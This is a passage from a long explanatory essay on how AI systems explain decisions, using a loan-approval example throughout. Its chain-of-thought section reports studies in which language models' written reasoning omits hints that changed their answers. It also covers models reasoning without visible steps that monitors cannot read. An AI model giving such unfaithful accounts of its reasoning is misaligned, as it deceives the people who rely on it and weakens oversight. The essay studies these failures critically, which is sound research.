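└── backing: only R1 or R2 could give this
    ├── R1 needs steady income: not among the facts
    └── R2 needs guarantor: not among the facts
```

R3 needs both of its conditions, so not having low debt is enough to block it. A program that stops there will report only the debt to C. To report everything that has to change, a program has to keep checking conditions after the result is settled.

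Refusals take more work to explain as the number of rules grows. If a bank had 20 separate rules for approving loans, an approved applicant would need to see only one proof, but a refused applicant would need to see where each of the 20 rules failed. Refused applicants are also usually the ones who want an explanation. The difficulty comes from how the bank wrote its rules, though. If it had written rules for refusing people and approved everyone else, refusals would have proofs and approvals would be harder to explain.

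Software can turn the rules around automatically. Answer set programming is a kind of logic programming that people often use for planning and scheduling, and its rules can contain "not". One system for running such programs, s(CASP), generates a matching set of rules for when a conclusion fails. For the loan program, they would amount to this:

```
R4: no approval if high debt
R5: no approval if no backing
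R6: no backing if no steady income and no guarantor
```

C's refusal now has two proofs, one from R4 and one from R5 and R6. They start from the facts {high debt} and {no income, no guarantor}, respectively, which are C's two sufficient reasons.

These proofs rely on the bank having recorded everything relevant. If C has a guarantor but a clerk forgot to enter one, the program can't find the fact and treats it as false. The explanation "no guarantor" then accurately describes the program's reasoning but is wrong about C. A better explanation would distinguish "C has no guarantor" from "we have no record of a guarantor", since the second wording might prompt C to correct the mistake.

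Rules with "not" can also produce circular explanations. Suppose a program assigns cases to two loan officers using the rules "Ana takes the case if Ben does not" and "Ben takes the case if Ana does not". These rules allow two consistent outcomes, called answer sets, and the software may return either. If it returns the one in which Ana takes the case, the explanation is that Ben doesn't take it, and the explanation for that is that Ana does. This shows that the outcome fits the rules, but not why the software returned it instead of the other.

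### How MYCIN replayed its rules

MYCIN, a program from the 1970s, helped doctors identify the organisms causing an infection and choose drugs to treat it. It worked backwards from a goal, such as identifying an organism. It looked for rules that could achieve the goal, and the conditions of those rules became new goals. It settled some of these by asking the doctor.

*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes the "history tree" that the program kept of each consultation. For every goal, the tree recorded which rules the program had tried, which had succeeded and why the others had failed. The doctor could explore the tree with two commands. WHY moved up the tree, from a question to the goal behind it, and HOW moved down, from a conclusion to its grounds.

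In one consultation, MYCIN asked whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. The doctor typed WHY, and the program printed the rule it was trying to use. MYCIN had already established the rule's other three conditions, which were properties of the organism. If the patient had also not caught the infection in hospital, there would be strong evidence, rated 0.8, that the organism belonged to the enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria. The doctor typed WHY again, and MYCIN printed the next higher goal, which was to identify the exact organism. The doctor then typed HOW to ask how MYCIN had established two of the three properties. It had derived one from another rule. For the other, it printed "You said so" and the number of the question the doctor had answered.

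If the loan program worked this way and asked whether B had a guarantor, WHY would produce R2, because a guarantor would establish backing. A second WHY would produce R3.

MYCIN's programmers built all its rules from about 60 basic components, each with an English template, so the program could translate any rule, including new ones, without a separately written explanation. The explanations therefore matched the rules even when the rules changed. But the programmers wrote their knowledge of how MYCIN chose and ran rules into the explanation code by hand. If they had changed that procedure without updating the explanation code, the explanations could have become false.

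MYCIN's conclusions also differed from the loan program's because they usually rested on several proofs together. When a doctor asked how MYCIN had concluded that an organism was E. coli, it listed three rules that had brought the cumulative certainty to 0.47, then 0.55, then 0.74. Any one of these would have accurately explained part of the reasoning, but a doctor who saw only one would have misjudged how much evidence there was.

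To explain why it had not reached a conclusion, MYCIN looked for every rule that could have reached it. When asked why it had ruled out streptococcus, it found only one such rule, which had failed because it required a round organism and this one was a rod. When a doctor asked how it had used the organism's need for oxygen, MYCIN listed three rules that had used this fact, five that had failed because of it, and nine that would have used it but had failed. The doctor could then ask about each failed rule by number. This spared the doctor a page of details about failures, but the doctor had to know which ones were worth asking about.

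### What the rules left out

MYCIN's explanations looked like good teaching material, so Clancey built a program called GUIDON that used the rules to teach medical students. Clancey reports in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* that the explanations were surprisingly little use to a student. They repeated the rules faithfully, but the rules left out much of what the experts knew.

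One of MYCIN's rules advised against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight, because the drug binds to growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth. The WHY command could show the rule but not this reason. MYCIN could prescribe correctly without this information, but a doctor who has only the rule can't judge when to break it, for example if the child's life is in danger and no other drug will work.

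MYCIN's explanations also left out the strategy behind its questions. The program tried rules in the order in which people had entered them, so a student looking for a medical reason why it might ask about alcoholism before steroids would find none. In other cases there was a good reason for the order, but only the person who had ordered the rule's conditions knew it. For example, MYCIN established that a patient had meningitis before it asked whether the infection was bacterial, but it could not explain why.

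The conditions in a rule could also serve different purposes. One rule applied if the patient was over 17 and an alcoholic. The rule's author had included the age condition to avoid asking about alcoholism in children, who are rarely alcoholics, and not as evidence about the infection. On a proof path, the age condition looks exactly like a medical reason, just as B's missing income looks like a reason on the path through a decision tree.

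Clancey gives two arguments against writing every missing step into the rules. First, the steps never run out. An explanation of how tetracycline binds to bone, for example, soon leads to the theory of chemical bonds. Second, experts don't reason through these steps in ordinary cases, and doctors often can't say why a rule they follow is correct. A more promising approach is to connect a rule to something the reader already understands. Clancey wrote a program that restated the data in 40 meningitis rules as steps in the typical course of an infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to the site, multiplies and causes symptoms. It linked alcoholism to infection, for example, by stating that organisms from the mouth and throat can get into the lungs and that the patient has less resistance to infection. Wallis and Shortliffe (1981) also worked on fitting explanations to the reader,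 with a prototype that reasoned from causal rules and took account of complexity and importance.

A familiar explanation can be false. Medical students long learned that low glucose in the fluid around the brain and spine points to bacterial meningitis because "bacteria eat glucose". Biological research has discredited this account, but Clancey still considers it a useful memory aid. It is plausible and leads students to the right diagnosis, so testing their predictions would not reveal that it is false.

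According to *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (2020), MYCIN's successor, NEOMYCIN, used a separate, explicit higher-level strategy to decide which rules to apply, so its explanations could refer to that strategy.

In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) writes that researchers in the 1970s thought an explanation of a rule was objective proof that the rule was correct. Clancey had since come to see it as a rationale, written afterwards, that helps people interpret and improve the rule. Clancey had once labelled a printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows", but writes that it would have been more accurate to call them the researchers' representations of what three doctors knew.

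### Keeping the reasons for the program

Around the same time, Swartout tried to record the reasons behind a program while it was being written. The test case was a program that advised doctors on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in large amounts. An early version could describe its own steps. For a patient with myxedema, a thyroid condition, it reported setting a reduction factor to 0.67, adding the condition to one internal list and removing it from another. This description was faithful, but it covered only bookkeeping and didn't tell the doctor why myxedema called for a lower dose.

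In *XPLAIN*, Swartout (1983) compares a program that can't justify its own steps to a cook who follows a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. The cake turns out well, but the cook can't justify the recipe. The programmer knew the reasons for the program's steps but left them out because the program could run without them.

XPLAIN solved this by writing the advice program itself and recording how it did so. It started with two bodies of knowledge. The domain model contained medical facts, for example that low potassium and digitalis can each make other parts of the heart take over from its natural pacemaker, which may cause a dangerous rhythm. The domain principles were general methods, such as reducing the dose of a drug if the patient has a condition that adds to the drug's dangerous effects.

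The system began with the goal "administer digitalis" and broke it into smaller goals, one of which was to anticipate poisoning. It then searched the domain model for conditions that fitted the principle and found two, low potassium and high calcium. For each, it wrote code to check whether the patient had the condition and, if so, lower the dose. The record of these steps linked every piece of code to the goal, principle and facts behind it.

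When a doctor asked why the new program asked for the potassium level, it could therefore cite the danger to the heart as the reason for reducing the dose. When the same doctor asked about calcium, it gave a shorter answer that noted the similarity to potassium.

In the loan example, the domain model might contain the claim that people with high debt are more likely to default, and a principle might be to avoid lending to people who are likely to default. C could then learn why the bank cares about debt. The system would have used the claim to write the rule, so this explanation would be more than a plausible argument that someone thought of afterwards. But the bank's beliefs about borrowers could still be false, and an XPLAIN-style system would repeat them in its explanations.

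XPLAIN could not handle some questions. In informal trials in 1979, Swartout had asked medical students and other trainees to use the older program and ask their questions aloud. One was unsure whether "stable" kidney function included function that was stable but abnormal. XPLAIN had no way of detecting this kind of misunderstanding. Its method also needs someone to write down the facts and principles first, so it can't supply reasons for a neural network that learned to make decisions from examples.

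### Which explanations auditors accepted

*The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice* (Ye and Johnson, 1995) compared how users respond to traces of a system's reasoning steps, justifications for those steps, and descriptions of its overall strategy. Twenty practising auditors evaluated the conclusions of a simulated auditing expert system that provided all three. The explanations made the auditors more willing to accept the system's advice, and justifications changed their attitudes most.

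This supports Swartout's view that users want more than a trace. But the study had only 20 participants, and it measured whether they accepted the advice, not whether they could predict the system's conclusions or recognise its mistakes. Ye and Johnson expected the results to apply in other fields where decisions are high-stakes, depend on judgement and are hard to check. Persuasive explanations are also most dangerous in those fields, because someone who accepts bad advice may never find out it was bad.

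### Proofs from ontologies

Proofs are still a common form of explanation for ontologies, which are collections of formal statements that define terms and relate them to one another. Software can derive further relations from these statements, and some of them come as a surprise. An earlier version of SNOMED CT, a medical ontology with hundreds of thousands of terms, implied that amputating a finger was a kind of arm amputation. In simplified form, the proof goes like this:

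1. Amputating a finger is an amputation whose site is a finger structure.
2. Every finger structure is an arm structure, because "arm structure" covers the arm and all its parts.
3. Any amputation whose site is an arm structure is an amputation of the arm.
4. Therefore, amputating a finger is an amputation of the arm.

The conclusion is absurd, but it follows from the statements, so at least one of them must be wrong. A doctor can see that the third is wrong, since it should apply only to the whole arm. The proof is useful here because the reader doesn't believe the conclusion. Without the proof, the doctor would have to search the entire ontology for the mistake.

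Many tools show only the smallest set of statements that implies the conclusion, which is similar to a sufficient reason. This is probably enough when there are three statements, but with 15, a reader may need a proof with intermediate conclusions to see how they fit together.

Alrabbaa and colleagues (2022), in *In the Head of the Beholder*, ran a series of studies on how people read such proofs. They compared trees with text and varied the proofs' length, their interactivity, and the shape of the formulas. They expected different groups to understand different layouts better, but found no evidence for this. Most participants preferred short, tree-shaped proofs when they compared the layouts directly, but this preference did not affect how well they understood the proofs.

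Tambwekar and Gombolay found almost the reverse with the self-driving car, where the decision tree improved people's predictions more than the text did, though people rated the text as more useful. The tasks were different, since one involved following an argument and the other predicting a car's next move. But in both cases, people's opinions of a layout were a poor guide to what they had learned from it.

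### Paths through knowledge graphs

Recommender systems that use a knowledge graph can produce explanations that resemble proof paths. A knowledge graph stores facts as links between things, for example from a film to its director. A streaming service might explain a recommendation with "You watched *Alien*, Ridley Scott directed *Alien*, and Ridley Scott directed this film". Each clause states one link in the path from the viewer to the recommended film.

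However, no rule connects the path to the recommendation. The path would be a proof if the system had the rule "recommend every film by a director whose work the viewer has watched", but then it would have to recommend all of Scott's films. The path shows that the viewer and the film are connected, but it doesn't show that the connection was enough for a recommendation.

Such connections are easy to find. Suppose a viewer has watched 30 films, each film is linked to 10 people and genres, and each person or genre is linked to 40 other films. That gives 30 × 10 × 40 = 12,000 paths from the viewer's history to other films. A service could choose its recommendations by another method, such as how much money it makes from each film, and still find a pleasant-looking path to nearly every film it recommends.

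Whether a path faithfully explains a recommendation depends on when the system found it. In *Reinforcement Knowledge Graph Reasoning for Explainable Recommendation*, Xian and colleagues (2019) trained a program to start at the user and move through the graph one link at a time until it reached a product to recommend. The path records how the program found the product, but it doesn't show why the program followed one link and not another, because a neural network made those choices. If a system scores the products first and looks for a path afterwards, the path is a post-hoc rationalisation. One test is to remove a link on the path and run the system again. If the recommendation stays the same, it did not depend on that link alone, though the system may have used another path the second time.

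Language models can also generate these paths, but they may include links that don't exist. Balloccu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Path Language Modelling for Explainable Recommendation over Knowledge Graph*, prevent this by restricting the model to links in the graph. "Faithful" here means that the path is true to the graph, so a faithful path isn't necessarily the reason for the recommendation.

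### Machine-checked mathematics

Mathematics most clearly separates proving something from explaining how a system found it. Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems write proofs that a computer can check. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, describe how a small trusted program, the kernel, checks proofs that may come from an untrusted source, with a result that doesn't depend on who or what wrote them.

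On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a large collection of mathematical results from an internal model, which it announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that around 45% of the 722 papers came with some Lean code. OpenAI soon withdrew three papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code.

A reader still has to know which statement the code proves. According to a passage from Xena that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes, for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One paper offers a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the paper, not the conjecture itself. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of research papers translated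 into Lean, also warns that people need to check whether each formal statement matches the original.

Even a complete and correct proof may leave its readers without understanding. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that believing a theorem because Lean has verified it is basically an appeal to authority, until one has studied the proof. In the loan program, for example, Lean could prove that the income-first and debt-first trees always agree by checking all eight kinds of applicant, but a reader would learn more from noticing that both trees express the same rule.

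A Lean proof also doesn't show how the model made its discovery. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) count complete Lean certificates for 42% of the results, but find that only ten came with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts. They object to OpenAI's description of these compressed summaries as "reasoning traces". For ten earlier results, OpenAI says that the model found the arguments, people used the same model to turn them into manuscripts, and the model wrote the Lean certificates afterwards (quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). OpenAI released the model's narration of its thinking separately, but no certificate can show whether such written reasoning is faithful.

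This matters little to mathematicians who only want to know whether a theorem is true, since a proof's validity doesn't depend on how someone found it. A loan applicant, though, wants to know why the system made its decision. Suppose C lives in the postcode where the bank's neural network refuses everyone. A second program could derive C's refusal from R4, and Lean could check every step. The proof would be correct, because C does fail the bank's official rules. But if C then paid off the debt and found a guarantor, the network would still refuse C because of the postcode, which appears nowhere in the proof.

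## Written reasoning of language models read as a proof path

Language models can write out reasoning in ordinary sentences, which researchers call a chain of thought. It often looks like a proof path. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model finding the perimeter of a right triangle whose short sides are 5 cm and 12 cm. The model writes that the third side is √(5² + 12²) = 13 cm, adds the three sides and answers 30 cm.

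A language model generates text one word or part of a word at a time. At each step, it calculates how likely each possible continuation is, given the text so far, and the software picks one. A user can get a chain of thought by asking the model to reason step by step before it answers. Developers also train "reasoning models" to do this by default.

Given a question x, the model first generates reasoning text c, then generates the answer from both x and c. The question can therefore affect the answer directly or through the text. Writing the steps down often improves accuracy. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a model answered 28% of algebra problems correctly without a chain of thought and 43% with one.

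A lay reader could easily take a language model's written reasoning for a proof path, because the steps come in order, words like "therefore" join them, and the answer comes at the end. Amii's *Unreliable narrators* (2026) compares the text to what a tutor might say to a student. According to the survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026), users tend to assume that the text accurately reveals how the model reached its answer.

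### A correct derivation for the wrong reason

Suppose the bank replaces its program with a language model and gives it the loan rule. B has low debt and a guarantor but no steady income. A clerk has added a note to B's application: "The branch manager expects this one to go through." The model approves B and writes, "B has low debt. B has no steady income, but a guarantor can take its place. B therefore meets the rule."

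Every sentence is true, and the text matches the proof the old program would have given. But suppose the model would have refused B without the note, because it wrongly treats a steady income as essential. Then the model approved B because of the note, which the text doesn't mention. A reader who checked the text line by line would find nothing wrong. If someone added the same note to C's application, the model might approve C too.

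Rules determined every step the old program took, so it could not have produced this proof for the wrong reason. No such rules limit what a language model writes next, so it may write "therefore" because the word is likely at that point, whether or not the next statement follows from the last.

Lanham and colleagues give an example of this. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The researchers had another model change 24% to 20% partway through the reasoning text. The original model continued and calculated 6%, which was not one of the five options. It then concluded that the answer was "therefore" 4.67%. Nothing leads from 6% to 4.67%, and another option, 7.2%, was closer to 6%.

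Nothing checks the written steps. Barez and colleagues describe how a model might calculate a triangle's third side as 16 cm, then use the correct value, 13 cm, in the next step without mentioning the correction. The final answer would be right, but a reader who followed the written steps would get a different one.

Even when every step is correct, the answer may not depend on the steps, as in B's case. Readers can't tell whether it does from the text alone, so researchers change the question or the written reasoning and check whether the answer changes.

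### Adding a hint to the question

To test whether a model's written reasoning leaves out influences on its answer, researchers can ask it a question twice, the second time with a hint towards a particular answer. They keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer and count how often the reasoning mentions the hint.

Turpin and colleagues ran an early version of this test in 2023. They reordered the answer options in a prompt's worked examples so that the correct option always had the same letter. According to Barez and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that letter for the new question too, but their written reasoning never mentioned the pattern. When the pattern pointed to a wrong option, the models wrote detailed arguments for it. Their accuracy fell by as much as 36%.

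*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint on multiple-choice questions from general and graduate-level science exams. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports the main results. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so lack of space alone does not explain the omissions.

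Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, with 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. All the hints pointed to wrong answers. They changed the answer in more than 10,000 cases, and the reasoning text mentioned the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and had little to do with their size. It also depended on the hint:

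| What the hint told the model | Share of texts that mentioned it |
|---|---|
| It had given this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| A tag in the question's data gives this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

These percentages depend heavily on the details of the test. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost twice the 39% that Chen, Benton and colleagues found. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that the new test accepted a broader range of mentions. Another automatic way of judging the same texts put the overall rate at 82.6% instead of 69.7%. Neither study therefore gives a reliable estimate of how often a model's reasoning text is faithful in general.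 Both found that the text often leaves out something that changed the answer. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2025) found the same with 11 models and over 9,000 test cases.

The clerk's note is most like the professor's opinion, but it points to the right decision, which may make it harder to detect. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time.

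### The text that readers see

Reasoning models produce a long reasoning text and then a shorter answer for the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares the two in 10,506 cases where a hint had changed the answer. The models mentioned the hint only in the reasoning text in 55.4% of these cases, in both texts in 32.4%, and in neither in 11.8%.

Young concludes from a similar gap that models recognise the influence of hints and suppress it in their answers. A simpler possibility is that short answers leave out most of the reasoning anyway. Both comparisons also relied on keywords, which can appear in a text that dismisses the hint. Whatever the cause, someone who reads only the answer will usually not learn about the hint.

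Many users can't read the full reasoning text. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI gave users of its reasoning models only summaries as of May 2026. Anthropic could show the full text or a summary written by a model, but some of its models left the reasoning out by default. A summary of the text about B could be accurate and still leave B unaware of the note.

### Altering the text

Researchers can also keep the question fixed and change the reasoning text. If the answer stays the same whatever the text contains, the text probably didn't produce that answer.

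In 2023, Lanham and colleagues tested whether a large model's answers depended on its written reasoning, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked the model for an answer. In other trials, they inserted a mistake and let the model continue. On three sets of school science questions, the model's answers with the full reasoning differed from its answers with none less than 10% of the time. On the algebra problems, they differed more than 60% of the time.

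This is probably because the model didn't need the text for the science questions. It got 96% of the easiest set right without any. Tests on models of different sizes support this. On seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after writing a chain of thought more often than one with 175 billion. On addition problems, larger models depended less on the text, and so did models of any size when the sums were easier.

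They also checked whether the text might be helping for reasons other than its content. The model might benefit just from having more time to compute, or the exact wording might carry information that people can't see. But replacing the text with dots did not improve accuracy over having no text, and paraphrasing the text hardly changed the results. For this model at least, the content seems to have mattered.

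If editing the written reasoning changes the answer, the model used the text, but the text may still be incomplete. If the answer stays the same, the result is also hard to interpret, because the model may have another way to reach that answer, as it may when researchers switch off a neuron. Barez and colleagues add that the edited text may be unlike anything the model would write, and the model may then behave unpredictably.

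### Unfaithful or incomplete

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a text is not necessarily unfaithful just because it leaves out a hint. A short text can't include everything that affected an answer, so an omission may only mean that the text is incomplete. On this view, B's text could be a true account of part of the reasoning.

One study reproduced the usual result: at least 80% of texts from three small models did not mention the hint that had changed the answer. But replacing those texts with three dots often changed the answer, in up to 60% of cases for one combination of model and hint type. The texts had therefore contributed to the answers.

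Zaman and Srivastava also measured how much of a hint's effect passed through the reasoning text. Suppose the model approves B with probability 0.2 without the note. If we add the note but keep the old reasoning text, the probability rises to 0.5, so the note's direct effect is 0.3. If we instead leave out the note but insert the text the model wrote when the note was there, the probability rises to 0.6, so the effect through the text is 0.4. With the professor hint, they found a clear effect through the text for all three models, although the texts did not mention the professor.

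This is good evidence that the text isn't always a justification for an answer the model had already reached. But it doesn't help B much, because the note could change the text, and the text could change the decision, without anyone learning about the note.

They also argue that models often mention the hint if they generate several texts. For one model and the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 texts mentioned it was close to 90%. But a chance of only 13% per text would be enough to produce this result, since 1 − 0.87¹⁶ is about 0.89, and an applicant who receives a single text would then usually not see the hint mentioned. For hints in the question's data or in a visual pattern, generating more texts made little difference with the small models.

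Zaman and Srivastava also report that the model they used to detect mentions of hints was often wrong. They repeated two of their tests on texts that contained none of the hint's words and reached the same conclusions. They do not claim that all chains of thought are faithful.

### When a model explains its answer afterwards

A user can also ask a model to explain an answer it has already given. This explanation cannot have influenced the answer, because the model generates it later. In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, Sarkar (2024) argues that the model produces the explanation the same way it produced the answer, by predicting likely text. The model has no record of its earlier computations to consult. Sarkar calls such explanations "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they seem to describe.

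Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it added 36 and 59 with its internal activity. The model combined features that perform addition with others that work like a lookup table, such as one for adding "something near 36 to something near 60". When someone asked how it had found the answer, its reply described the method that children learn at school, adding the digits and carrying the one. This description would be a good way to teach addition, but it leaves out part of what the model did.

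Trusting these accounts can cause harm. Sarkar recalls the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing nonexistent cases generated by ChatGPT. They had tried to check one by asking ChatGPT whether it was real, and the answer was yes.

Sarkar still sees a use for such text, because it can help people think critically about an answer. For example, a loan officer could ask for arguments for and against approving B and then check them against the application. Sarkar suggests that software should add a warning that the text does not explain the model's behaviour.

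Sarkar also applies the argument to explanations that a model gives together with its answer. The argument seems weaker for a chain of thought that comes before the answer, since that text is part of the model's input when it generates the answer. Lanham and colleagues' algebra results suggest that such text can greatly affect the answer.

### Whether the text counts as an explanation

Barez and colleagues require a chain of thought to meet four conditions before it counts as a faithful explanation. Each step must matter to the result, the answer must depend on the reasoning, the text must include every important factor, and the reasoning must be sound. B's text fails at least the third condition. The fourth seems too strict for faithfulness, because a model may reason badly and describe that reasoning accurately. Barez and colleagues partly concede this.

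They mainly worry about researchers who rely on the text without testing it. They had the language model GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers that used chains of thought, and found that 21.7% had methods or safety arguments that would fail if the text were unfaithful. This was true of 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI. They recommend testing the text before relying on it as an explanation, and reporting the results, but they don't want people to stop using it.

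Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, consider written reasoning an imperfect but promising way to notice when an AI system intends to misbehave. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, found that the reasoning was sometimes misleading even when the prompt contained no planted hint, though this was rare. They think the text is better for spotting unreliable answers than for confirming reliable ones.

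The argument for trusting the text is strongest when the model can't do the task without writing it. Suppose B has 40 small debts, and the model has to add them up to decide whether B's total debt is low. If it can't do this without writing down running totals, those totals must be part of how it reached the answer, and changing one would probably change the result.

Hint tests mostly measure whether the text reveals what influenced a decision, not whether the model used the calculations it wrote down. A clerk's note can influence a model without the model writing anything down, so it can affect the decision even if the sums in the text are real. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) similarly distinguishes why a model gave an answer from the steps it took. A text could accurately record the steps in a long calculation but be a poor guide to why the model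 approved the loan. People who suspect discrimination usually want to know the reasons, and a postcode can influence the model as easily as a note can, without appearing in the text.

### Harder problems without written steps

The range of tasks that need written steps is shrinking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how hard a maths problem models can solve without writing out any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes this as part of a wider decline in the properties that make it possible to oversee AI systems.

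Ordinary progress in training seems to be one reason models get better at reasoning without written steps. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) report that models are better at this if their initial training has made them better at predicting text. Some changes to a model's architecture have the same effect. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects more evidence for the link with prediction. Developers want models that predict text well, so they can't easily avoid this side effect.

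The argument from necessity no longer applies when a model can reach its decision without writing the text. The text may still be accurate, but if the model can add up B's 40 debts without writing anything down, the running totals might have played no part in the decision.

Training might make the text more informative. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe rewarding models for reasoning text that carries more information about their own output. Monitors then became better at predicting unsafe responses. This helps oversight, but a text, like the low-debt surrogate, can allow good predictions without being faithful.

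Another approach is to take the final decision away from the language model. Lyu and colleagues (2023) had a model translate each question into a program or a set of logical statements, which ordinary software ran to get the answer. The bank could have a language model turn B's application into the facts "low debt" and "guarantor" and let the old program apply the loan rules. B would then receive a real proof path, and the clerk's note could not change the rules, though it could still affect the translation. If a similar note led the model to record C's high debt as low and invent a guarantor, the program would produce a valid proof that C should get the loan.

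## And-or graphs

An and-or graph has three kinds of node. An and-node stands for a result that needs all the branches below it, and an or-node for a result that needs only one. A terminal node, or leaf, has no branches below it and stands for something a person or program can check directly, such as an applicant's debt. A solution subgraph is a part of the graph that is enough to establish the result at the top. It includes every branch below each of its and-nodes and one branch below each of its or-nodes, and all its leaves hold.

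And-or graphs come from early AI research on problem reduction, which means solving a problem by breaking it into easier ones. James Slagle's program SAINT solved calculus problems this way at MIT in the early 1960s. To integrate x² + x·eˣ, for example, a program can integrate the two terms separately. It needs both answers, so the sum is an and-node. It might try integration by parts or a substitution on x·eˣ. Only one method has to work, so the choice of method is an or-node. Nils Nilsson's textbook *Problem-Solving Methods in Artificial Intelligence* (1971) describes such graphs in general and how to search them for a solution.

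### The loan rule as a graph

The loan rule is AND(low debt, OR(income, guarantor)):

```
approve (AND)
├── low debt
└── backing (OR)
    ├── steady income
    └── guarantor
```

All three leaves hold for A, so A has two solution subgraphs, one through the income and one through the guarantor. Each corresponds to one of A's two proofs. If A loses the guarantor, the solution through the income remains. Both solutions require low debt, so A would have no solution without it.

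None of the leaves hold for C. A reader can find out what C must change by working down from the top. C must fix every failed branch of an and-node but only one branch of a failed or-node, so C must lower the debt and find either an income or a guarantor. If C knows how much effort each change would take, the combination that takes the least effort can be found by adding the amounts at the and-node and taking the smaller amount at the or-node.

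The graph also gives the reasons for a refusal. Swapping "and" with "or" and negating each leaf turns it into OR(high debt, AND(no income, no guarantor)), which contains C's two sufficient reasons.

As with the trees, more than one graph fits the program. For example, OR(AND(low debt, income), AND(low debt, guarantor)) gives the same decisions. Neither graph shows which condition the program checks first. An applicant can ignore the order, but an engineer looking for a fault may need to know it.

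### Rules that count

Suppose another bank approves anyone who meets at least 5 of 10 conditions. No single node in an and-or graph can express this rule, because a node requires either all of its branches or at least one. Written as a flat list of alternatives, the rule becomes an or-node with 252 branches, one for each way of choosing 5 conditions from 10. Each branch is an and-node with five leaves, for 1,260 leaves in total. An applicant who meets all ten conditions has 252 solution subgraphs, and none of them is a better explanation than the others.

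A graph can be much smaller if it draws each goal only once. An applicant meets at least 5 of the 10 conditions if they meet at least 5 of the first 9, or if they meet the tenth and at least 4 of the first 9. Breaking down these goals in the same way produces the same smaller goals repeatedly, so the graph needs only 30 goals. But a goal like "at least 3 of the first 6" means little to an applicant, who would learn more from the sentence "you need at least 5 of these 10".

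The problem gets worse if the conditions have different weights, as they do in most credit scores. A designer can use a node that counts the branches that hold or sums their weights, much as TREPAN added "at least *m* of *n*" questions to decision trees. This makes the graph short again, but the reader has to do arithmetic to see which combinations are enough.

### Grammars for images and actions

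Song-Chun Zhu and David Mumford adapted and-or graphs to computer vision in *A Stochastic Grammar of Images* (2006). A grammar here is a set of rules for building complex things from simpler ones. An and-node divides something into parts, such as a face into eyes, a nose and a mouth. An or-node lists the forms that a part can take, such as an open or a closed eye, and gives each a probability. The leaves are small pieces of an image. Zhu and Mumford also added sideways links for relations between parts, such as the two eyes in a face usually being level with each other.

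To interpret an image, a program picks one branch at every or-node. The result is a parse graph, the grammar's version of a solution subgraph. Apart from the effect of the sideways links, the graph's probability is the product of the probabilities of the chosen branches. If faces have open eyes with probability 0.9 and a beard with probability 0.2, a bearded face with open eyes has a probability of 0.18.

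An or-node in a grammar selects exactly one branch. In the loan graph, both branches of the or-node can hold at once, so A has a spare. Someone who reads a grammar the same way may see backups that don't exist. The probabilities measure how common each alternative is. They are easy to mistake for weights, but a common alternative doesn't necessarily count for more in a decision.

### A robot that opens medicine bottles

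In *A tale of two explanations*, Edmonds, Gao and colleagues (2019) used a grammar of actions to control a robot and explain its behaviour. They started with 64 demonstrations of people opening medicine bottles while wearing a glove with force sensors. One bottle had no safety lock, one had a push-and-twist cap, and one had a pinch-and-twist cap. The glove was necessary because a video can't show how hard someone is pressing.

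The robot learned two models from the demonstrations. One was a temporal and-or graph, in which the parts of an and-node follow each other in time. A learning program built it from the sequences of actions, favouring small graphs that made the observed sequences likely. A much simplified version might look like this:

```
open the bottle (AND, in this order)
├── grasp the cap
├── loosen the cap (OR)
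│   ├── push, then twist    0.5
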